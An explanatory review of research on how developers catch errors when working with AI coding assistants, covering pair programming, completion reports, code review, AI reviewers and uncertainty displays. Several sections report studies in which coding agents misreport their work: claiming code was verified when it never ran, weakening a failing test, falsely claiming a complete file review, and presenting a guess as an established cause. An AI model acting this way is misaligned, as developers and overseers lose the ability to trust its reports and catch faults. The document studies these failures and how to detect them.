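Developers can work with a colleague and an assistant at the same time. For *Human-Human-AI Triadic Programming*, Daryanto, Wilhelm and colleagues (2026) had 20 computer science students, in ten pairs whose members knew each other, solve programming problems in three conditions: as a pair with a shared AI, as a pair with one AI each, and alone with an AI. Each task lasted 17 minutes. The AI gave hints instead of full solutions, commented when students ran their code, and could check a block of code on request.

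| Measure | Pair, shared AI | Pair, one AI each | Alone with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code generated by the AI | 1.4% | 1.2% | 23.1% |
| AI suggestions used, discussed or followed up | 67.2% | 45.0% | 83.1% |
| Average number of remarks by participants | 144.3 | 133.6 | 35.9 |
| Remarks that disagreed | 2.84% | 2.77% | 1.11% |
| Remarks that acknowledged or accepted | 16.42% | 14.45% | 6.69% |

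Multiplying the shares by the number of remarks gives about four disagreements per task in pairs and 0.4 for students working alone. Even per person, students in pairs disagreed several times as often. But they also agreed more. In all three conditions, students made five to six accepting remarks for each disagreement, so having a partner seems to have increased discussion overall more than it shifted the balance towards objections. The figure for solo work is also uncertain because it is based on fewer than ten disagreements.

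The results don't show whether the second person raised objections that the AI had missed. Daryanto and colleagues classified only what the students said and didn't count the AI's objections. A student's disagreement could have been with the partner, the AI or the pair's own earlier idea. The most direct evidence comes from P18, who said her partner "would catch my mistakes that I didn't even think twice about". She didn't say whether the AI had missed the same mistakes.

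Students said they used less AI code because they felt watched. P6 would try to understand the code first if somebody could see the prompts. In the questionnaire, students with a shared AI felt much more responsible for understanding its suggestions (6.05 on a seven-point scale, against 2.80 when alone). But with one AI each, they felt no more responsible than when alone (2.60), and they still used almost no AI-generated code. Perhaps having somebody else to talk to mattered more than being watched. One pair hardly talked, and 56% of their final code came from the AI.

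The additional discussion in pairs didn't lead to more finished work. Students working alone completed an average of 1.7 of the three subtasks and pairs completed about 1.5, a difference too small to show that either group did better. The pairs also used twice as much human time. The experiment had no pairs working without AI, so it can't show what the AI contributed to the pairs' work.

A longer classroom study found more benefit from a human partner. *Will Your Next Pair Programming Partner Be Human?* (Lyu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) followed 39 undergraduates through six assignments over a semester. Students scored highest when they worked in human teams with AI and lowest when they worked alone with it. They mostly asked the AI about syntax and concepts, and exchanged ideas with their human partners. The partners may have improved scores by objecting to bad ideas, but they may also have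 done so by sharing the work.

### Professionals who talk to colleagues less

Evidence on professionals is less direct. Developers interviewed by Stray and colleagues, whose study Welter and colleagues cite, said they rarely used AI assistants while pairing with another person. This suggests that engineers usually talk with their assistants when no one else is watching.

Developers who use AI may talk less with their colleagues. In *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience*, Mali, Leinonen and Edwards (2026) surveyed 48 programmers, 33 of them software engineers, about their work with and without AI. The programmers rated how much they talked through technical problems with peers on a five-point scale, and the average was 3.06 with AI and 4.00 without. Twenty-six gave a lower rating for work with AI, and three gave a higher one. They also reported reviewing other developers' code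 less when working with AI. These ratings are impressions, partly from memory, and the researchers did not record how often the programmers spoke to colleagues.

Across the whole survey, programmers with five or more years of experience reported larger differences between work with and without AI than newer programmers did. The sample was too small to establish this specifically for conversations with peers. Still, the overall result is a reason not to assume that senior engineers discuss code as they did before they started using an assistant.

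An agreeable assistant might make those conversations less appealing too. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* reports the effect in its title, though not for programmers. An engineer loses little by asking the assistant instead of a colleague about syntax, but if she no longer tells a colleague, "I think it's a race", she may lose her best chance of hearing about the cache.

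## Checking finished work: completion reports and code review

A developer who never tells a colleague her theory can still catch the mistake once the work is done. Suppose she leaves a coding agent to fix the checkout bug on its own. It adds the lock, then reports that it has fixed the race condition and that all tests pass. She can take its word, look at what it did, or read the code. A colleague or a second AI may also review the change before it goes live.

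### What "all tests pass" can hide

Sometimes the agent never tested the code it delivered. *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, compares their final reports with logs of what they did. In one group of tasks, six reports conflicted with the logs. In four of these, the agent claimed that code worked or that it had verified the code, although the final version had never run. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, vouched for a file that differed from every version it had run.

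Tests can also run without checking anything. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, reused the test code from an earlier study of AI reviewers. For one benchmark, this code defined its assertions (the statements that compare a program's result with the right answer) but never called them, so a wrong program could pass. An agent can also let a wrong program pass by weakening a failing test. If the shop had a test requiring a new price to appear within a second, the agent could raise the limit to a day. The cache might have expired by then, in which case the test would pass and the agent could truthfully report that all tests pass.

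A test based on the developer's mistake is probably the hardest kind of flawed test to notice. An agent that thinks the bug is a race condition might write a test that starts two price updates at once and checks that neither overwrites the other. The lock passes this test, which may be well written but never loads the page after a price change.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case, in which a user's plugin hung on startup. The agent rebuilt the plugin and started it in 19 milliseconds in a test that used a mock client, a stand-in for the real services. It then told the user that the plugin should start normally. The user tried it immediately and it hung. The test had passed, as the agent said, but it left out the part of the system that contained the fault.

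### How often completion reports are wrong

Yang and colleagues compared 435 completion reports with the logs of the agents' actions. Each report came from a different real session in SWE-chat, a collection of logs that developers agreed to share. Of these reports, 162 (37%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, meaning one that the log contradicted or did not support, and 100 contained two or more. Judging by accuracy figures they give for a later experiment, about one in five checkable claims was unfaithful.

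Not all of these were false confirmations. Yang and colleagues classified claims by type in a different sample, made up of 339 claims that the agent admitted were wrong or unsupported after a user challenged them. Of these, 69% overstated what the work had achieved. Others gave a wrong count or credited an edit to the wrong screen. The proportions may differ among claims that nobody challenged.

Another 12% were faulty technical explanations, which often presented a guess as an established cause. In a session about silent audio, a preliminary assessment suggested that one component might not be receiving sound. In its final report, the agent said that the component carried no audio and caused the silence, though nothing in the log had isolated it as the cause. Similarly, if the checkout developer writes "I think it's a race", the agent could turn her guess into a finding by reporting "Fixed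 the race condition".

Controlled tests give higher rates. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked 12 models to review sets of files, for instance to decide whether a payments service was ready for release. They counted a file as opened if the agent saw even one line unique to it. In 68% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. It falsely claimed a complete review in 52.8% of these incomplete runs and did not mention the unopened files in another 27.5%.

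Agents' claims to have completed a review were unreliable. Agents opened every file in 366 runs and falsely claimed to have done so in 409. Even if every agent in the first group said its review was complete, at most 47% of such claims were true. Agents that made false claims also missed 58% of the defects that the researchers had planted, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file.

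Smyth and colleagues chose large, scattered sets of files because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, so their rates apply to long and tedious reviews. Claude Fable 5 gave a misleading account in 40 of its 100 runs. In Anthropic's tests, described earlier, the same model wrote dishonest summaries of its coding work in 4.6% of cases. A developer can't use either figure to predict how often Fable 5 will mislead her, but together they suggest that she should be most careful when the job was long and dull.

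Agents' admissions of failure seem more trustworthy than their claims of completion. In *AgentSWE*, agents claimed completion in all nine unsupported final reports. None of the 21 reports in which they admitted failure or only partial success conflicted with the logs. A developer with limited time can therefore usually believe an agent that says it fell short, and focus on checking the ones that say they finished.

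### Whether developers notice false reports

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, used a language model to search 20,574 real sessions for moments when a developer objected to something the agent had done. The search found 16,118 objections, 22.6% of them about the agent misreporting its own work. This share grew over time while the overall rate of problems fell. It may have grown only because other problems declined faster, so the increase doesn't show that agents made more false reports.

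Comparing the two studies gives a rough idea of how many false reports developers miss. The sessions studied by Tang and colleagues contain about 18 objections to misreporting per 100 sessions. Yang and colleagues looked at only one report per session and found unfaithful claims in 37 out of 100. If both figures held for the same sessions, developers would have objected to at most about half of the unfaithful reports, and to a smaller share if the sessions contained other unfaithful reports.

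The comparison is limited because the two studies drew on different sets of sessions, and Tang and colleagues could only count objections that developers typed. They would have missed developers who quietly fixed the code themselves, or who saw a wrong count and didn't care. Still, the evidence comes from ordinary work, and it suggests that many false reports go unchallenged.

When developers did object, they had often learned of the problem by using the software. In one session, a user reported that database tables were missing. The agent added code to create them and said this ensured they would exist. The user restarted the server and got the same errors, because the new code discarded every command it was supposed to run. In another session, the mistake was visible in the report itself. The agent had added only four tasks but reported that the number pending had risen from 6 to 14, and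 the user asked how that had happened.

The stale price would pass both kinds of check for a while, because the page might look right all afternoon and the completion report, "Fixed the race condition", contains no odd number to alert the developer.

The log is more useful. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra each report and the log behind it, and asked, "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?" It flagged 60% of the unfaithful claims and 4% of the faithful ones. With a detailed procedure based on their list of error types, it flagged 87% and 2%. Some of that improvement may come from teaching the model the researchers' own idea of what counts as unfaithful, since the same team wrote the procedure and labelled the claims. Still, even the one-line question would be an easy check for a developer back from lunch. It might also catch the false diagnosis, because nothing in the agent's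 log would show that two updates had collided.

Few developers seem to use logs this way. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and found that only 20% logged or audited what their agents did. Yet 41% said they often encountered agents that claimed to have finished when parts of the work were missing or broken.

### Approving an agent's actions

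The developer could also watch the agent as it works and check each action it asks her to approve. Some actions, such as opening a sensitive file, leave no trace in the finished code. Requests can also give her reason to doubt a later report, for example if the agent asks to run only one test file and then reports that all tests pass.

Wu and colleagues asked how often developers approved seven types of action without looking closely. 64% often did so for at least one type. By type, the share ranged from 21% for reading secrets or other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools.

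Of the 105 developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. The difference was too small to establish that careful reviewers behaved differently. However, developers who inspected diffs (line-by-line displays of what changed) approved some risky actions less often, including destructive commands.

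Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to say they often approved something without close review (70%, compared with 43% of those who didn't). The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how long and how often people had used agents. Perhaps people who report incidents are also more candid about their own habits. All these answers are self-reports. Approving an action quickly can also be sensible if the agent is working in an isolated copy of the project, where it can do little harm.

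In *I'm Not Reading All of That*, Catalan, Monderin and colleagues (2026) watched four software engineers use the coding agent Cline to write a script that copied data between Excel files. The engineers' experience ranged from less than one year to more than ten, and they had no time limit. The researchers, from Samsung's research institute in the Philippines and a Canadian university, call the study formative, meaning that it was small, early and intended to guide later design.

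All four paid close attention while Cline was planning. Once it began to write and run code, two looked away from the screen, and another said, "I'm not reading all of that". At the end they judged the work mainly by whether the Excel file looked right. The most experienced engineer noticed inconsistencies in the output and prompted Cline until they were gone, but nobody changed the code once the file was correct.

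The researchers then closed the editor and asked questions about the script. None of the four could say how many functions it had. Only two understood what the first function did, and only two felt confident that the script could handle unusual cases.

Catalan and colleagues studied only four engineers, too few to show what engineers in general do. The prompt came from a dataset, so the engineers had no stake in the result and no theory of their own to defend. The researchers also planted no error, so the study didn't test whether the engineers would catch one. It does illustrate the habit of looking into the code only when the output looks wrong, which would let a wrong fix through.

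### Reviewing code with an AI's comments on the page

In code review, another developer reads a change before it joins the main code. Researchers can measure detection fairly directly by planting faults in a program and counting how many the reviewers find. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, did this with 29 people, 28 of them professional developers and one a former developer who had returned to university. The study used GPT-4, so its findings about the AI's performance are now out of date, but developers' reactions may have changed less.

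The researchers planted 48 issues in 12 small programs. Most were problems of structure or documentation, but some were bugs, such as a hexadecimal conversion that used base 8 instead of 16. Each developer was supposed to review three programs, one with no AI, one with a ChatGPT review to start from, and one with a review that correctly listed every planted issue. The developers believed that the complete review also came from an AI, though the researchers had written it and asked ChatGPT to rephrase it. The table covers 24 reviews in each condition.

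| Measure | No AI | ChatGPT's review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted issues listed in the review they started from (average) | – | 42% | 100% |
| Planted issues in the final review (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Issues of any kind reported (average) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Time taken (median, minutes) | 37 | 42 | 50 |
| Reviewer's confidence, from 1 to 5 (average) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |
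| Different lines commented on by all reviewers together | 484 | 371 | 407 |

ChatGPT's comments made the reviews longer without helping developers find more of the planted issues. Two outside developers rated each issue's severity from 1 to 3. The planted issues averaged 2.2 and the additional ones ChatGPT raised averaged 1.6, so the longer reviews mostly added minor points. The differences in time and confidence were not statistically significant.

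The developers kept 89% of the issues that ChatGPT had raised and added few of the planted issues it had missed. ChatGPT's reviews listed an average of 42% of the planted issues, and the developers' final reviews listed a median of 50%. This suggests that the developers found about one in seven of the issues ChatGPT had missed, though the estimate is crude because it mixes an average with a median. The missed issues were probably harder to find than the rest. For one program, ChatGPT reported no issues at all, although the researchers had planted four. At most two developers saw that review, too few to show how people react when an AI wrongly reports that a program has no issues.

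Developers also focused more on the places the AI had marked. A typical review covered about the same number of lines in every condition, but reviews that started from the same comments overlapped more. The 24 manual reviews together covered 484 different lines, compared with 371 for those that started from ChatGPT's comments. A second reviewer therefore adds less when both reviewers start from the same AI review.

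Human comments can also steer reviewers, sometimes usefully. Tufano and colleagues summarise an earlier experiment by Spadini and colleagues in which 85 people, 57 of them practitioners, each reviewed one change with or without existing comments. The comments helped people find certain types of bug they would otherwise have missed. Tufano and colleagues also describe an experiment in which reviewers were more likely to find a bug when its file was shown first. A comment about the cache would have helped a reviewer of the checkout change, but one about the lock's name would have drawn attention to the lock.

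Experience did not help the developers in the main experiment find more of the planted issues. They had between 3 and 35 years of experience, and the estimated effect of each additional year was slightly negative and close to zero. However, more experienced developers were significantly more confident in their reviews, by about a quarter of a point for every ten years. The programs were small and needed no special knowledge, so expertise had little chance to help. Even so, a senior engineer's confidence in her review is a poor indicator of how many faults she has found.

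Tufano and colleagues recommend that reviewers inspect the code themselves before they look at an AI's comments, but developers may not want to work in that order. In *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (Aðalsteinsson, Magnússon and colleagues, 2025), ten employees of WirelessCar, a Swedish software company, reviewed one change with an AI summary shown first and another with an AI that only answered questions. They generally preferred to see the summary first, especially for large or unfamiliar changes. The researchers did not count the faults they found. Reviewers benefit most from an explanation when a change is unfamiliar, which is also when they are least able to tell if the explanation is wrong.

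### Code labelled as AI-written

*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) tested whether telling reviewers that an AI wrote the code makes them more careful. In the study, 32 practitioners from 20 organisations each reviewed four short Python files while a device tracked their eyes. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as the output of a fictional AI tool. Some participants saw a passage with the label and others saw the same passage without it, so any difference came from the label.

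Participants spent longer looking at labelled code. The label added about 15 seconds, or 60%, on a complex 25-line passage, but made almost no difference on very short ones. Their eye jumps were the same length with or without the label. The researchers take shorter jumps as a sign of more detailed reading, so they conclude that people read labelled code for longer but no more thoroughly. Several participants, however, said they had reviewed it more thoroughly.

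The researchers had planted faults in the files, but they did not measure how many faults participants found, and they told participants they wouldn't assess their performance. The experiment therefore can't show whether the additional time helped participants find faults. Participants may have spent some of that time reading the label, which included the prompt that had supposedly produced the code.

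Fourteen of the 32 said they used this prompt in their review, and seven of them treated it as a requirement to check the code against. Checking the code against the prompt is a good way to catch an AI that misunderstood its instructions. It would not work for the checkout page, because if the prompt says "Add a lock to fix the race", a reviewer will find that the code matches it.

Reviewers' beliefs about AI also affected what they looked for. Those who trusted it more expected sound logic and checked the style, while those who trusted it less concentrated on the logic. Khojah and colleagues cite an experiment by Bertram and colleagues in which reviewers looked more at the tests, and less at the code, when they believed a machine had written the patch. Looking at the tests would not help much if the agent had made the same mistake in them as in the code.

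### Is an AI reviewer an independent check?

Many teams now have a second AI review what the first one wrote. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested three Claude models as reviewers of 90 patches that other agents had written for Django, a framework for building websites. Every patch had passed the tests of a standard benchmark, but stronger tests and a later check of the labels classed 55 as wrong and 35 as correct. The reviewers could read the whole project and run their own tests, and each model reviewed every patch at three levels of reasoning effort. The table gives the results for the lowest and highest levels. A few reviews by the smaller models gave no usable verdict and count as rejections.

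| Reviewer | Effort | Wrong patches rejected (hit rate) | Correct patches rejected (false-alarm rate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Low | 33% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | High | 55% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Low | 35% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | High | 51% | 9% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Low | 22% | 6% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | High | 49% | 11% |

A rejection from any of these reviewers was strong evidence of a fault, but an approval was weaker evidence of correctness. The researchers estimated that about 83% of patches like these would be correct without any review, compared with 91% of those that Opus accepted at high effort. That gain of about eight percentage points is larger than the three points in the invented example of the 40 proposals, but about one in eleven accepted patches would still be wrong.

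The reviewers may have done better than the table suggests. Shen and colleagues used another AI to judge the cases and found that, for 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the original bug report probably did not ask for the behaviour the stronger test checked. A reviewer who accepted such a patch may have been right. The lead author works at Trust My Bot, a company whose tool uses AI review to decide which code can go through, but the paper still concludes that none of the settings makes a strong gate.

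Asking the same reviewer again would not have helped much. Shen and colleagues repeated 20 of the Opus reviews at high effort, and no verdict changed. With so few repeats, the true rate of change could be as high as 16%, but a second approval from the same model is clearly not an independent opinion.

A different model might miss different errors. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each wrote solutions to 116 programming-contest problems. Each model then reviewed both sets, without being able to run the code, and returned a final version.

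| Writer | Reviewer | Wrong solutions fixed | Correct solutions broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 |

The reviewer's programming skill mattered more than its independence. Claude, the better programmer, was also the better reviewer of both models' code. It fixed more of GPT-5.5's mistakes than GPT-5.5 did, while GPT-5.5 fixed no more of Claude's mistakes than Claude did and broke 13 solutions that had been correct. The most successful pairing, in which GPT-5.5 wrote the code and Claude reviewed it, solved 104 problems, but Claude working alone solved 106 at about half the cost.

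Claude had made only ten mistakes, so there is little evidence about who can find them. Contest problems also state exactly what a program must do, unlike the checkout ticket. A reviewer of that ticket needs to doubt the diagnosis, and a weaker model that has never seen the developer's theory might do this better than a stronger one that has.

### What the author says about the change

Reviewers usually see the author's title and description as well as the code. The checkout change might be titled "Fix race condition in price updates". An AI reviewer that accepts this title will check whether the lock prevents the race, which it does. Shen and colleagues avoided this problem by giving their reviewers the original bug report and withholding any messages from the agent that wrote the patch. Their results therefore come from favourable conditions, in which the reviewer could compare the patch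 with the symptom.

Evidence on how framing affects AI reviewers is mixed. Farrag cites research by Mao and colleagues in which agents damaged correct work after being told it was faulty. In a study by Zhan and colleagues, also cited by Farrag, telling two AI judges that all tests had passed had no significant effect on their verdicts. Perhaps an instruction to repair something influences a model more than a reassuring remark. Neither finding involves a wrong diagnosis, which gives the reviewer a plausible reason for the change and a false standard for judging it.

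### When an AI reviewer objects to correct code

Developers would soon learn to ignore an AI reviewer that rejects too much correct code. In a study by Jin and Chen, models that had to explain their verdict and propose a fix rejected 60.7% of correct programs on average. Farrag repeated the study in November 2026 on the same short programs with six newer models, including Claude Haiku 5.5. The newer models rejected 20.3% of correct programs under the original scoring method.

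Even this figure was too high, because many of the programs labeled correct had defects. Some had passed only because their tests never called the assertions. Farrag rechecked the programs and found defects that a first audit had missed in 79 of them. With the labels corrected, the reviewers rejected 5.9% of correct programs when they had to explain and propose a fix, and 3.7% when they gave only a verdict. So when an AI reviewer objects to code that passes its tests, the reviewer may be right.

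These reviewers accepted only about 1% of the faulty programs, while those in the Django study accepted around half or more, probably because the faults were different. Farrag used short functions with known bugs and a clear statement of what each function should do. The Django patches had already passed one set of tests, so the easy mistakes were gone. The lock is more like the Django patches, and a team that judges its AI reviewer by how well it finds obvious bugs will overestimate how likely it is to catch a wrong diagnosis.

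Unlike approvals, objections often give the developer something to check. In one of Farrag's examples, Claude Haiku rejected a function for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. It traced what happened with 35 and 21, showed that the function would keep calling itself with the same arguments, and proposed a fix that passed the tests. Across the correct rejections, 93% of the proposed fixes passed. A developer can run the example and see the problem for herself within a minute. If the reviewer approves her lock, she gets no such example and has to think of her own, such as changing a price and reloading the page.

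## Interface cues that show uncertainty or disagreement

If the assistant approves the developer's lock without explanation, she has nothing to check, but the editor could give her something. It could colour the code most likely to be wrong, show an objection next to her proposal, or withhold the lock until she answers a question about it. Researchers have built tools that do each of these things, but they designed most of them to catch the AI's mistakes. Those tools won't necessarily show when the assistant has accepted one of hers.

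Few commercial tools have prioritized such cues. *The Design Space of LLM-Based AI Coding Assistants* (Lau and Guo, 2025) compared 58 products and 32 academic prototypes as of mid-2025. The products mostly competed on speed, while the tools that deliberately slowed programmers down were prototypes. Partial exceptions included Windsurf and Replit, which sometimes asked clarifying questions, and Cursor, which could split a request into steps and wait for approval of each.

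### Highlighting doubtful code

A language model writes code one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every token that could come next. An editor can highlight the tokens in the generated code that had low probabilities. *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this highlighting helps programmers find errors.

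Their 30 participants worked at a large American technology company. Half had more than five years' experience with Python, but 16 had never used an AI code-completion tool. Each participant corrected three short programs written by Codex, an OpenAI model from 2022, and had up to ten minutes for each. One program had no highlights, another had highlights on improbable tokens, and the third had highlights on tokens that programmers were likely to edit. To find the tokens likely to be edited, the researchers asked nine other programmers to repair the programs, with six working on each, and marked every token that at least four of the six changed.

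| Average | No highlights | Improbable tokens | Tokens likely to be edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes spent (at most 10) | 9.3 | 9.6 | 8.6 |
| Tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Characters added | 149 | 122 | 92 |
| Usefulness of the highlights, from 1 to 7 | – | 2.9 | 3.9 |

Highlighting improbable tokens gave no benefit over no highlighting. When likely edits were highlighted instead, participants finished significantly faster than with improbable tokens highlighted, and they added significantly fewer characters than with no highlighting. But their time advantage over no highlighting fell just short of statistical significance, and the differences in tests passed could be due to chance.

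Participants did not follow every highlight. They left 35% of the tokens likely to be edited unchanged when these were highlighted, and 54% when they weren't. Highlighting improbable tokens hardly affected what people changed, since they left 74% unchanged with highlights and 77% without. One participant saw so many of these highlights that he ignored them as noise.

Better highlights may bring a different risk, which is that programmers rely on them too much. One program added an unwanted zero to every answer. Deleting the highlighted zero was enough to pass the tests, but the program still failed on one unusual input. About as many people missed this remaining error with the highlights as without, but those with the highlights submitted their work sooner. Vasconcelos and colleagues see this as a possible sign of overreliance. The highlights were unlikely to mark an error that the tests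 missed, because they came from the edits of programmers who had also used tests to check their repairs.

The study is now mainly of historical interest, because Codex made mistakes that current models rarely make, such as mixing in syntax from another language, and the edit predictions covered only these few programs. *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (2025) extends the idea by training a predictor on repairs to more than 1,000 problems, checked with hidden tests, to estimate which parts of new code will need to change. That could help a developer find a bug in the lock, but a lock that works correctly needs no repair, even if using one was the wrong choice.

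### Why a wrong premise looks certain

The probability behind these highlights depends on what the developer asked for. For the token at position t, it is

P(token t | the request and tokens 1 to t − 1).

If the request is "Add a lock to fix the race", code that takes a lock is about the most probable thing the model could write. The uncertainty highlights would probably fall on the lock's name, since many names would do. The developer needs to know how likely a race is, given that an old price appears on the page, but the token probabilities in the lock code don't measure that. Stating the diagnosis more firmly would probably make the matching code even more probable, so the editor would show less uncertainty.

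Token probabilities mislead even when the request is sound. In *HiLDe*, Anaya González, Rothkopf and colleagues (2025) point out that models are often unsure about trivial choices, such as the wording of a debug message, and sure about popular library functions that don't suit the task. Averaging the probabilities over a whole program doesn't fix this. In *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026), the older model CodeLlama gave its tokens an average probability of 0.962 in programs that passed their tests and 0.956 in programs that failed. The least confident tenth of the tokens separated passing from failing programs somewhat better, at 0.703 against 0.651. If the scores were roughly bell-shaped, that measure would rank a random passing program above a random failing one about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

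### Confidence as a number

An assistant could instead attach one number to its answer, such as "90% sure". The number is useful only if it has good calibration, meaning that stated confidence matches how often the answer is right. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) gives the usual definition. A model is perfectly calibrated if, for every level of confidence p,

P(correct | confidence = p) = p.

One common measure, expected calibration error, averages the gap between confidence and accuracy over groups of answers with similar confidence. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

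An assistant's confidence scores can be perfectly calibrated without helping the developer find her flawed proposals. Of the 40 proposals in the invented example, 30 were sound. An assistant that rated every one "75% likely to be sound" would be perfectly calibrated, but she would learn nothing about which ones to check. Suppose another assistant gave 90% to 30 proposals, of which 27 were sound, and 30% to the other ten, of which three were sound. She would then know to check those ten first. Both assistants have a calibration error of zero, but the first has a Brier score of 0.19 and the second 0.12 (lower is better).

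The developer also needs to know what a confidence score refers to. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) notes that most earlier work compared confidence with whether code functions correctly, not with whether it is secure. Confidence in the code is also different from confidence in the diagnosis. An assistant could be justifiably 95% sure that its lock stops two updates from colliding, and the developer could easily read this as 95% confidence that the checkout page is fixed.

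Coding agents have tended to overestimate their chances of success. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) compared agents' estimates with their results. GPT-5.2 Codex succeeded on 35% of the tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 on 27% and Gemini 3 Pro on 22%, and all three overestimated their success. In an example from the paper, an agent puts the chance of success at 72% before any code exists. A second agent, monitoring the work, raises the estimate to 78% because the first has "correctly diagnosed the problem". If the diagnosis came from a developer who was wrong, the higher estimate would make her more confident in it. Newer models succeed more often and may judge themselves better, but a developer would need to compare their estimates with results to know.

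The form of the answer seems to matter too. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) tested a model on questions that it should have treated as uncertain. The model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of cases when it answered in words, 27% when it could abstain, and 80% when it gave a number. The questions were not about code, but the result is a reason to be wary of percentages, which look more exact than words. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traces part of the problem to a small set of model components that raise stated confidence whether or not the answer is correct. It proposes that training on human preferences may strengthen this tendency, which would mean that inflated confidence and sycophancy share a source.

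Researchers can also estimate an agent's success from the model's internal activity instead of what it writes. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) describes a probe that averages this activity at the points where the model chose an action, then uses the average to estimate the chance of success. The probe is trained on coding tasks that tests have marked as solved or failed. It might expose a false confirmation, since an agent's internal activity could differ from its report. But if the training tasks all state their problems correctly, they include no requests based on a wrong diagnosis. A team would need to add such requests to the training data before relying on the probe's estimates for them.

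Developers may not want a single score for a whole program. Several participants in the highlighting study disliked that design because it didn't help them locate an error. One said he felt little difference between 80 and 90 percent.

### Showing the alternatives

An interface can list alternatives for the developer to compare with the assistant's choice. HiLDe, a tool built by Anaya González and colleagues, does this inside the code. At each step, it takes the model's other likely tokens and has the model continue the line from each one. A second model then explains how each version differs from the original and rates how much the difference matters. HiLDe highlights only the places where an alternative would make a significant difference, and the programmer can open the list there and swap one in.

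Eighteen regular users of AI assistants tried HiLDe on short programming tasks prone to security mistakes. Only two were professional software engineers, and the others were mostly graduate students. They did two tasks with HiLDe and two with a standard assistant, which ran on the same model and offered up to five complete versions of the code. Nobody told them to focus on security. Their code averaged 2.67 vulnerabilities with HiLDe and 3.89 with the standard assistant, or 31% fewer with HiLDe. They considered a suggestion for about 76 seconds before accepting it with HiLDe, compared with 36 seconds with the standard assistant, but reported no significant increase in workload.

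HiLDe's alternatives helped when they included a better option. For storing passwords, the standard assistant suggested only a fast hashing method that attackers can reverse by brute force, and every solution written with that assistant was insecure. HiLDe listed stronger methods. On another task, people often chose a HiLDe alternative that made a file path safer but left it open to attack through links to other files. Nobody using HiLDe found the complete fix, but one participant using the standard assistant found it after reading outside documentation. A list can apparently make people feel they have seen all the options.

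Several users of the standard assistant also took repetition as a sign of correctness. One called a pattern "standard procedure" when it kept appearing across versions. The versions all came from one model answering one prompt, so their agreement was weak evidence that the pattern was correct, as with the examples in Batista and Griffiths's number puzzle.

HiLDe's effect on trust is unclear. According to the paper's text, people trusted AI-written code more after using HiLDe, but its ratings are lower for HiLDe (3.39) than for the standard assistant (3.72). If the ratings are right, seeing the alternatives made people slightly more sceptical, which would fit their slower acceptance.

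HiLDe could expose unwarranted agreement with a weak design choice, such as a developer's preferred hashing method. It would help less with the checkout page. Because the model generates all its suggestions from the same request, the alternatives to a line that takes a lock are mostly other ways of taking a lock. To reveal the mistake, the list would have to appear earlier and contain possible causes of the stale price instead of lines of code.

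### Arguing against the developer

An assistant could also state the case against a proposal before carrying it out. The closest experiment comes from another field. In *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration*, Han and Martelaro (2026) asked 45 design students to improve a city website for reporting problems such as potholes. After a first draft, 15 reflected on their work, 15 followed written prompts about how different groups might object, and 15 received objections from an AI agent. The agent posted four objections, let the student respond, then posted four more, each in the voice of somebody the design would affect. All the students then revised their drafts.

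| Average per student | Reflection alone | Written prompts | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas edited | 0.53 | 1.60 | 1.93 |
| New ideas added | 2.13 | 0.80 | 1.27 |
| "Reconsidered what makes a design effective", from 1 to 7 | 4.00 | 5.47 | 5.47 |
| "Changed my design thinking", from 1 to 7 | 3.60 | 4.13 | 5.33 |

Students edited more of their ideas when the agent or written prompts challenged them than when they only reflected. The agent led to more edits than the written prompts, but the difference was not statistically significant, so a fixed list of questions might achieve much of the effect without an AI. More editing doesn't necessarily mean better designs, and students' ratings of how well they had met the goals did not differ significantly between groups.

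The students labelled about half of the agent's objections useful and a quarter not useful. They could also mark ideas they wanted no more objections to, and 11 of the 15 did. Some marked their decision to use AI or a chatbot. A developer with the same option might well mark her diagnosis, since it is the part she feels surest about. One student found the constant criticism discouraging. Others felt more confident because their ideas had been "tested". Han and Martelaro consider this a risk, since an AI's objections are no substitute for trying a design on real users.

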